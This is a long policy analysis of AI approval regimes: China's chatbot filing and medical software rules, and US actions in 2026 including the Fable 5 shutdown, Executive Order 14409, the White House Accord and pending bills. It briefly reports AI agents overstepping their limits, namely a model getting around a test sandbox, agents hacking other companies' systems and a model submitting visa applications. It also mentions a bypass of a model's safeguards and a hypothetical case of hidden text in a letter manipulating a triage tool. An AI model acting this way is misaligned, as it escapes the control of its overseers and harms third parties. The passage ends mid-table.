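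Chinese officials take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. NDTV's *Explained*, a Reuters report, describes a 2024 safety framework, issued under the CAC's guidance, that raised the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A 2025 version added a principle of preventing loss of control. In May 2026, a policy on AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, directed developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. The government has also started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

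So far these documents have not added a test of dangerous capabilities to filing. In July 2026, China was developing a state-led benchmark for large models that covers risks including data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The lack of a dangerous-capability test matters because Chinese models are now capable enough to cause concern. In August 2026, researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at the UK's AI Security Institute.

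China controls the export of AI models separately. Since 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry has required companies to register before they export certain AI technologies, while it consults on permanent restrictions, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered so that they can publish models openly and license them abroad, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. This registration covers the transfer of technology and does not require a company to pass the chatbot test.

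### Research, internal use and business customers

Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train and test a model of any size without filing. A bank can give its staff an unfiled chatbot, although laws on personal data and trade secrets still apply. The exclusion is permanent and requires no application.

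This approach suits a regime concerned with what the public reads, but it is much less suited to controlling dangerous capabilities, because a model that can write malware may be just as dangerous when a company's own staff use it or if it escapes during testing.

The Measures do not define "the public", so it is unclear whether they cover services sold to businesses. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two readings. Under the first, a service for a few named companies is not public if access is closed and only their staff use it. Under the second, a standard product sold to any business that wants it is public, and so is one that customers build into their own products for outsiders. A supplier that sells to businesses therefore cannot safely assume it is exempt.

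### Medical software and emergencies

Article 23 of the Measures requires providers to obtain any other permit the law demands, so filing does not replace medical approval. The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) regulates medical devices. Under State Council regulations of 2021, makers of low-risk Class I devices only notify the authorities, while Class II devices need approval from a provincial regulator and Class III devices need approval from the NMPA.

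The NMPA's 2021 guidance on classifying AI software puts a program in Class III if it helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients and its algorithm is not yet well established in medicine. A similar program that only processes or measures data goes into Class II. The guidance counts software as a device only if it analyses data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose. A chatbot that advises patients based on symptoms they describe would fall outside China's device rules, unlike in the United States.

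Such a chatbot must still complete filing if it is open to the public. The 2025 standard requires safeguards that match the risk when a service provides medical information, and it counts grossly inaccurate answers as a risk. It sets no minimum for medical accuracy and requires no clinical evidence, so the check is far weaker than a device review.

The Interim Measures have no emergency route. A company that wanted to offer the public a new chatbot during an epidemic would have to file as usual, though a hospital could use the same model internally. Under the 2021 medical device regulations, however, the national health authority can propose emergency use of a device during a very serious public health emergency, and the NMPA can agree to it for a limited purpose and period.

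### Workable licensing, censorship or a barrier?

The procedure works administratively. Chinese authorities have processed 1,245 services in a little over three years, nearly as many as the AI devices the FDA has authorised in three decades. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a firm that earns money by advising foreign companies, describes their filings as having become routine. The comparison with the FDA is little evidence of quality, because each Chinese provider writes the test questions and marks its own service's answers.

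Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sees political control as the main purpose of the standards. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) concludes that they reflect leaders' concern about AI producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The required keyword library supports this view. Providers need at least 200 keywords for each risk to socialist core values and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but the standard sets no minimum for privacy or harm to health. Many other rules, such as those on consent for personal data, would be ordinary in Europe.

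CSET also doubts that companies rushing to release models will follow the standards closely, and the police findings a year later support that doubt.

The argument that filing keeps out small firms has mixed support. The question banks require a fixed but modest amount of work. At one minute per item, reviewing the minimum 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal tests would take about 93 hours, which is little compared with the work of training a model. Keeping licence and consent records for all the training data is harder, and a start-up may struggle to survive a wait of several months.

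Most small companies can avoid this work by registering, but only if they build on a filed model. A start-up that substantially adapts an open-source model may have to go through the full procedure, while one that pays an established developer for access does not. The rule therefore gives small firms a reason to buy access from large ones.

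## US government review of frontier models in 2026

No US law requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, but the federal government intervened in three releases in the spring and summer of 2026, using export law, private pressure and an executive order. By October, critics were calling the government's voluntary review process a licensing system.

### The dispute over Mythos

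Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, announced its Mythos model in early April 2026. Mythos can find and exploit weaknesses in a wide range of important software. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release, so it shared the model only with selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, to help them secure their systems. It then proposed adding about 70 more, for a total of around 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). At the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the expansion.

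Officials reportedly had two concerns. The first, which had some basis, was security. Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that a small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The second was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more customers without hampering the government's use of the model. A regulator would not normally treat its own access to a product as a reason to keep it from others.

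The reports mention an objection but no legal order. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Anthropic had refused to give the military unconditional use of its models, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic was challenging the government's measures in court.

### Executive Order 14409

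In May, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying an order on security review before release and compared it to FDA drug approval (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). President Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, who has advised him on AI, raised concerns. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm.

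The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and set the threshold above which it is a "covered frontier model".
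2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting other security and technology officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

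The 30 days come before a model's release to partners, not its public release. The order does not limit how long a model may stay with partners, so the process could take much longer than a month. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

Section 3(c) of the order adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to government departments. The Commerce Department could therefore still require a licence under export law without contradicting the order.

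The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the order does not define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. It also says the review could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The government would thus be a customer for the models it reviews.

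### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had given the government access before the launch, and government testers had helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards.

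At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying it now needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. The government reportedly acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking.

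The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Its "deemed export" rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. To act quickly, the department used what a legal analysis on Mondaq calls an "is informed" letter, which tells one exporter that it needs a licence for a particular product without setting a general rule. The department had sent similar letters to Nvidia about products for China, but had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

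The directive still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model off the market for Americans too, and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. The article gives no direct proof, but it cites an Axios report in which an official said that the administration had already tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

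It is unsettled whether the export law covers this situation. Rasser, citing an analysis in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that the software never leaves the country when a foreign user queries a model on American servers. The government could reply that the model's answers do leave the country and may contain technical information that the law controls. That argument would be stronger for answers that contain such information than for every use of a general chatbot.

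Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. It argued that no statute gave the government this power and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on them.

On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

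Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved US organisations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The Commerce Department explains many of its export restrictions in the Federal Register, but it negotiated this settlement privately, so other developers have little guidance on what would satisfy the department.

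### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The administration also asked OpenAI to stagger its release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations, according to reports that Mondaq summarises. The restricted phase lasted two weeks. About 100 organisations had access, and nobody has published how the government or OpenAI chose them (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

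No legal order forced OpenAI to agree, as far as the reports show. But the request came the same summer as the action against Anthropic, and a company that refused might reasonably have expected a similar letter. De Mooy thinks the laboratories probably calculated that resisting would harm them more than complying. If she is right, the government gained much of the power of a licensing authority by using its export powers once.

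The agencies finished the framework for voluntary review by their deadline of 1 August. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration also reportedly told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

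### The White House Accord

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

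Each signatory promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

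The accord lists a wider range of threats than the June order, which covers only cyber capabilities. But it is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The signatories left open the option of making the steps law later.

In October, Trump created a task force to oversee AI, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force soon told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and remedy it immediately, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The directive followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications.

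The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on those in the table. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported this three days later.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety, appoint an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
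| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for the controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The auditors will have no deadline, and they may start without a standard to audit against because the companies have another month to put their minimum standards in place. An EU notified body is also paid by the company it assesses, but it can refuse a certificate that the company needs before it can sell its product. An auditor under the accord can only report to the board, and the company can release its model whatever the report concludes.

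### The seven questions

The seven questions used to describe other approval regimes also apply to the government's process, but many of them can't be fully answered. The framework is unpublished, so the answers in the table come mainly from the June order.

| Question | Public answer | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review? | Advanced cyber capabilities above a threshold | The threshold and the tests |
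| Who reviews? | The NSA director designates models; three agencies lead the framework | Who tests a model, and who decides whether to seek a delay |
| What evidence must the developer supply? | Access to the model | Anything else, such as test results or training data |
| What standard decides? | None | Which findings would justify a delay or restriction |
| What happens at the deadline? | Access lasts up to 30 days | When the clock starts, whether it can be extended and what follows |
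| What counts as a new version? | None | Whether updates need another review |
| Which exemptions apply? | Developers may decline to take part | Whether open-weight or already released models are treated differently |

The lack of a standard is the most serious gap. An applicant to the FDA knows that its device must be substantially equivalent to an older one, and a Chinese provider knows that its chatbot must answer at least 90% of the test questions acceptably. No published document explains what would make a US developer's model fail. Anthropic could not learn this from the letter of 12 June either, because Lutnick gave no specific details of the security concern.

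The question about new versions is already practical. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic improved those safeguards. If safeguards decide how a model is treated, a developer that later relaxes a filter because of customer complaints changes the product in the way that matters most. There is no public indication of whether the developer should go back to the government first.

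Some secrecy is defensible because published tests would show developers how to stay just below the threshold and show attackers which capabilities the government fears most. But De Mooy points out that export law has long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. The government could do the same for AI by publishing a rough screen, such as the computing power used in training, and keeping its tests secret. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since later training can add capabilities with little extra computing. She therefore wants it to serve only as a first filter.

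De Mooy also proposes that developers should be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. That would give the government an incentive to finish on time. It would also allow the release of a dangerous model if the reviewers were slow, although the government could still use its emergency powers.

### Hospitals and emergency services

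Organisations that use a frontier model can lose access to it with almost no notice. De Mooy counts health systems among those with an "uncertain dependency", but she gives no example of harm to patients from the June shutdown. The best-documented disruption is commercial. Legion alleges that its Canadian teams' loss of access significantly affected its business.

A hospital or call centre that used Fable 5 in June could have switched to another model, because the order covered only two, but the safety of doing so would have depended on the task. Staff could have checked drafted letters as they went. When summarising patient records or transcribing emergency calls, the new model might have made different mistakes, and nobody could have tested it properly in an evening. For those tasks, it would have been safer to go back to working without the software, provided enough staff still knew how.

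Replacing a withdrawn model is harder for software that counts as a medical device. If the software is built on another company's general-purpose model, its maker might need a new FDA submission to switch models, unless its predetermined change control plan already covers the change. If a submission is needed, the hospital would lose the tool until the FDA cleared the new version or the government restored the old model.

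In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality. If developers learn to check nationality, a future order might not shut a model down for everyone. But a hospital's American nurses could then be allowed to use a tool that is off limits to their foreign colleagues on the same ward.

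Neither the June order nor the accord provides for any of this. The order mentions rural hospitals only as organisations that should get easier access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It contains no notice period, transition or exemption for essential services. It could increase the risk, because it encourages hospitals to adopt the kind of model the government is most likely to restrict. The framework may deal with continuity, but hospitals cannot plan around it because it is unpublished.

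Precautions are therefore up to the hospital. It can test a second model in advance, preferably from another developer, since an order may cover everything that one company sells. It can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, which no supplier can switch off remotely, though it would need staff to maintain the model and might get worse results. The government could help, with little downside, by giving essential services a few days to switch before an order takes effect. It has already shown that it can distinguish between users by letting selected US organisations back onto Mythos 5 four days before it lifted the controls.

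### The dispute over the June order

The administration presents the shutdown as temporary and reluctant. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort" after the White House had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. Sacks wrote at the time that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable 5 to return to general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). When the controls ended, Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that the model had "alignment" with US interests.

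The outcome partly supports this defence. The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 came back with a better filter against the reported technique. The shutdown was possible only because the model was on Anthropic's own servers. If the company had published the weights, an order would have come too late, so an official who suspected a serious danger had a reason to act while an order could still work. But the defence does not explain why the letter omitted the details Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

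Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the day of the order. It called the finding narrow and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers. Anthropic's later tests showed that weaker models already on the market could produce the same results, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

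Under the rule for when review is worthwhile, this disagreement is about H, the harm that the restriction could avert. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, H was close to zero and even a short shutdown did more harm than good. The government's case must be that the bypass might have led to more dangerous uses that nobody had yet found. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the view that H was close to zero. It reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but CAISI's own assessment is not available to confirm this.

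Anthropic wants the government to have statutory power to block unsafe releases, using a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Several critics take a similar position. Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the June action the "worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. Before the shutdown, Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, had already criticised the executive order for relying on broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

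Rasser proposes that Congress create an agency to conduct a 30-day review before release. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary order after a 72-hour review, but the order would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. Under those rules, the government could still have restricted Fable 5 in June, but only after making some findings of its own. The remedy could also have been milder, since Rasser thinks that a narrow bypass might call for only a fix and closer monitoring.

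By late June, some companies that had welcomed Trump's light approach to AI were also looking back fondly on the kind of regulation his predecessor favoured, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Companies can plan for a published rule even if they dislike it.

The government can now stop a release, as critics say, but the term "licensing system" is only partly accurate. Anthropic needed a licence to offer its two models to foreigners from 12 to 30 June. Since then, as far as public documents show, developers have been free to release models without the government's consent. The arrangement is closer to what Biber and Ruhl call a notice-of-intent system, in which an applicant goes ahead unless the agency acts to stop it. Here, however, giving notice is optional, the grounds for stopping a release are secret, and the power to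 stop one comes from a law that Congress wrote for exports. Mythos 5 is the exception, because Lutnick's letter allowed only organisations that the government had approved to use it.

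## US bills that would make approval mandatory

In June 2026, the US government had to use export law to stop a frontier model. Six proposals would give it powers written for AI, and two of them would clearly make developers wait for permission. The American AI Security Act would hold a model back while the National Security Agency (NSA) reviews it, and Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework would require federal approval for high-risk systems. The other four would make developers take part in tests, let officials or a judge block a model, or ban some systems outright.

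In the tables, the entries for the Energy Department bill come from its text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), and from Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, which describes the bill's trigger. The entries for Sanders and Casar's bill come from their own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The other entries come from MeriTalk, for the American AI Security Act; Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026); Stan's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026); and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). "None reported" means that these sources mention none.

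| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Trigger | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill, in committee since September 2025 | Computing power used in training | Energy Department |
| American AI Security Act | House bill, introduced 10 November, in committee | First release of a covered model, or release after substantial modification | NSA |
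| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, sent to members of Congress | Very large models from developers with high AI revenue or research spending | Registered outside evaluators; a federal judge decides on any block |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Under negotiation in September, no published text | The most advanced capabilities | In dispute |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026 | Human-level ability across many tasks, or ability to disempower humanity; a pause covers other advanced AI | New cabinet-level agency |
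| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | Framework, not an introduced bill | Being an AI company; releasing a high-risk system | Congress or a new charter authority; federal testers |

| Proposal | Evidence | Standard | Deadline | Effect of silence | Substantial modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Code, data, weights and training details, on request | Taking part; no pass mark | None | Release allowed if the developer has met its duties | Makes the modifier a developer; no new test required |
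| Security Act | Access to the model, safety tests, deployment plans | NSA recommendations carried out | 30 days, plus 30 | Release allowed | New review |
| Anthropic's draft | Safety plans, public reports, outside reviews | No foreseeable, near-term catastrophe of listed kinds | 72 hours for evaluators to report an imminent risk | Release allowed | None reported |
| Senate draft | Not settled | Model not judged unsafe | None reported | Not settled | None reported |
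| Superintelligence ban | Left to the new agency | No permission for superintelligence; rules to come for the rest | None | Pause continues | Counts systems that somebody can "easily" modify into superintelligence |
| Charter framework | Tests in isolated government facilities | Demonstrated safety | None reported for a system; charters last 10 years | No release | None reported |

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. An earlier bill, proposed about two weeks before the end of the previous Congress, has already lapsed. It would have set up an AI safety review office and prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws.

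The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump could still veto a bill, and in September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, the sponsors would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

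### A compulsory test with no pass mark

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. Section 4 would require each developer of an "advanced" system to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and supply the materials the department asks for. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying with these duties, and the penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

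The department would test how likely a system is to cause a serious incident and give the developer a formal report. The bill does not require the developer to wait for this report or act on it, so a company could lawfully release a model that did very badly in testing. The bill therefore falls short of prior authorisation.

The department might still gain something close to a veto, because it decides which materials are necessary, the bill does not limit how much it can ask for, and a developer cannot release its system until it has supplied them. An official could hold up a model for months by asking for more training data.

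The bill looks like a first step towards a stricter law. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any "certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures". The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists two cosponsors and no floor debate.

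The minimum fine is the same for developers of every size. A year of violations would cost at least $365 million, or 0.7% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year. A medical software firm that earns $20 million a year would owe a full year's revenue after 20 days.

### NSA review on a clock

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November. Gottheimer had welcomed Executive Order 14409 in June but said that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

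The bill would turn the order's optional access into a duty, and the NSA would look for help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. The Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. The review would work as follows:

1. Before releasing a covered model, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
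2. The NSA has 30 days to evaluate the model and can extend this once by another 30.
3. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it deploys the model.
4. If the government does not finish in time, the developer may deploy anyway.

The third step makes this a form of prior authorisation, although the bill uses the word "recommendations". MeriTalk does not mention any right for developers to appeal recommendations they think are unreasonable. Gottheimer prefers government reviewers because outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them. That is a good reason for the NSA to assess cyberattack risks, which fall within its field. It is less clear that the NSA should assess biological risks, and the bill would work better if the regulations brought in experts from other departments.

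### Who has to go to court

Anthropic's draft starts from the opposite default. A developer may release its model unless the government persuades a judge to stop it, and the government could ask only if all of the following were true:

- the danger is foreseeable and near-term;
- it could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people;
- it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

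Only the Commerce Department could apply, and only to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Covered developers would also have to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators. They could pay these evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

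Baker Botts points out that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused damage on this scale. The government could still use the power, because the test concerns foreseeable harm, but it would have to persuade a judge with a prediction. The list of causes is a more serious limit. If a hospital program ranked patients wrongly and 60 of them died, the deaths would pass the threshold, but the power would not apply because medical error is not on the list.

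The June shutdown could not have happened as it did under this draft, because the Commerce Department acted by letter without going to a judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that change. A company spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the draft lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work.

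In September, the Senate negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were considering a stronger government power. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The model would presumably stay blocked unless a judge intervened, whereas under Anthropic's draft a suspect model stays available until a judge rules. Developers would also have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

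Stan reports that the senators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz, who chairs the committee that would handle the bill, had cancelled a session on it before the August recess. He will lose the chair when Democrats take over in January, so any agreement will need new terms or new negotiators.

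### A pause, a ban and a charter

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar described their ban on artificial superintelligence as "forthcoming legislation" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They had not released its text that day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that they introduced the bill later that month.

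The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which no agency could approve. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new regulator is running and has set rules and "model review processes". The pause would have the same effect as refusing approval, so if Congress passed the bill but was slow to fund the regulator, even safe models could not proceed.

Reason objects to the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Today's best models already match or exceed human performance on many tasks, and a strict regulator could reasonably conclude that they are superintelligent. A definition this loose is a poor basis for the bill's penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the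 "corporate death penalty" for companies.

Jayapal's framework, released on 1 October, combines a licence for the company with approval for each product. Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would decide on charters for smaller companies. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would also have to demonstrate the system's safety in an isolated government testing facility. Companies would need to keep an emergency shutdown mechanism that federal inspectors could trigger.

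Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the idea and compares AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which have long had to meet public terms. But specialised agencies make most of the decisions about those industries. If Congress had to renew a large company's charter every ten years, renewal would depend on which party held a majority that year, whatever the company's safety record. The framework also does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a hospital group that builds its own software would need a charter.

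### Bills that stop a model later

Two House bills often come up in the same debate but would not require approval. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create a Commerce Department post with power to license independent organisations to audit developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk" (U.S. Congress, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models, Lau and colleagues write, citing Politico.

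The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems. The act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million from outside customers in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass it before January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

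### Exceptions for medicine, emergencies, defence and research

The sections of the Risk Evaluation Act that contain its duties and its ban have no exception for medical devices, emergency services, defence or research, but some of the Act's definitions create partial exceptions. Deploying a system means providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so a laboratory may use its own untested model internally. The laboratory must still take part in the programme, because the definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". Selling a model to the Pentagon counts as deployment, and so does publishing an open-source model for researchers.

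Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* mentions an exemption in the American AI Security Act. Regulations under the act could create one, and the Defense Department would help write them, so an exemption for military models is more likely than one for hospitals.

Sanders and Casar's summary says that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligence and makes no exception for any of the four. Broadband Breakfast reports no exceptions in Jayapal's framework. Anthropic's draft is private and the Senate terms have no public text, so nobody outside the talks can check either for exceptions.

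Anthropic's draft raises a different problem for medicine because it would prohibit every federal agency outside the Commerce Department from halting a model's deployment or internal use on its own. The FDA can act against an unsafe medical device, and if the device consists mostly of a covered model, stopping the device may also stop the model. The draft may well preserve the FDA's powers, but if it does not, Congress should add a sentence preserving them.

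The AI Kill Switch Act has one clear exception for testing. Companies must report incidents only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and his cosponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack began during a structured test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it.

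### A triage tool that needs a security fix

Suppose a hospital supplier retrains a large developer's covered model to rank emergency patients by urgency, and the FDA has cleared the tool. On day 0, a hospital discovers that text hidden in a referral letter can make the tool rank a patient as less urgent than she is. The supplier has a fix ready on day 2.

The Risk Evaluation Act and the American AI Security Act both regulate deployment, so nobody needs permission to switch the tool off. The hospital can return to triage by nurses on day 0 if it has enough nurses. The wait for the repaired tool depends on the kind of fix.

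| Fix | Risk Evaluation Act | American AI Security Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that removes hidden text, model unchanged | Day 2 | Day 2 | Day 2 |
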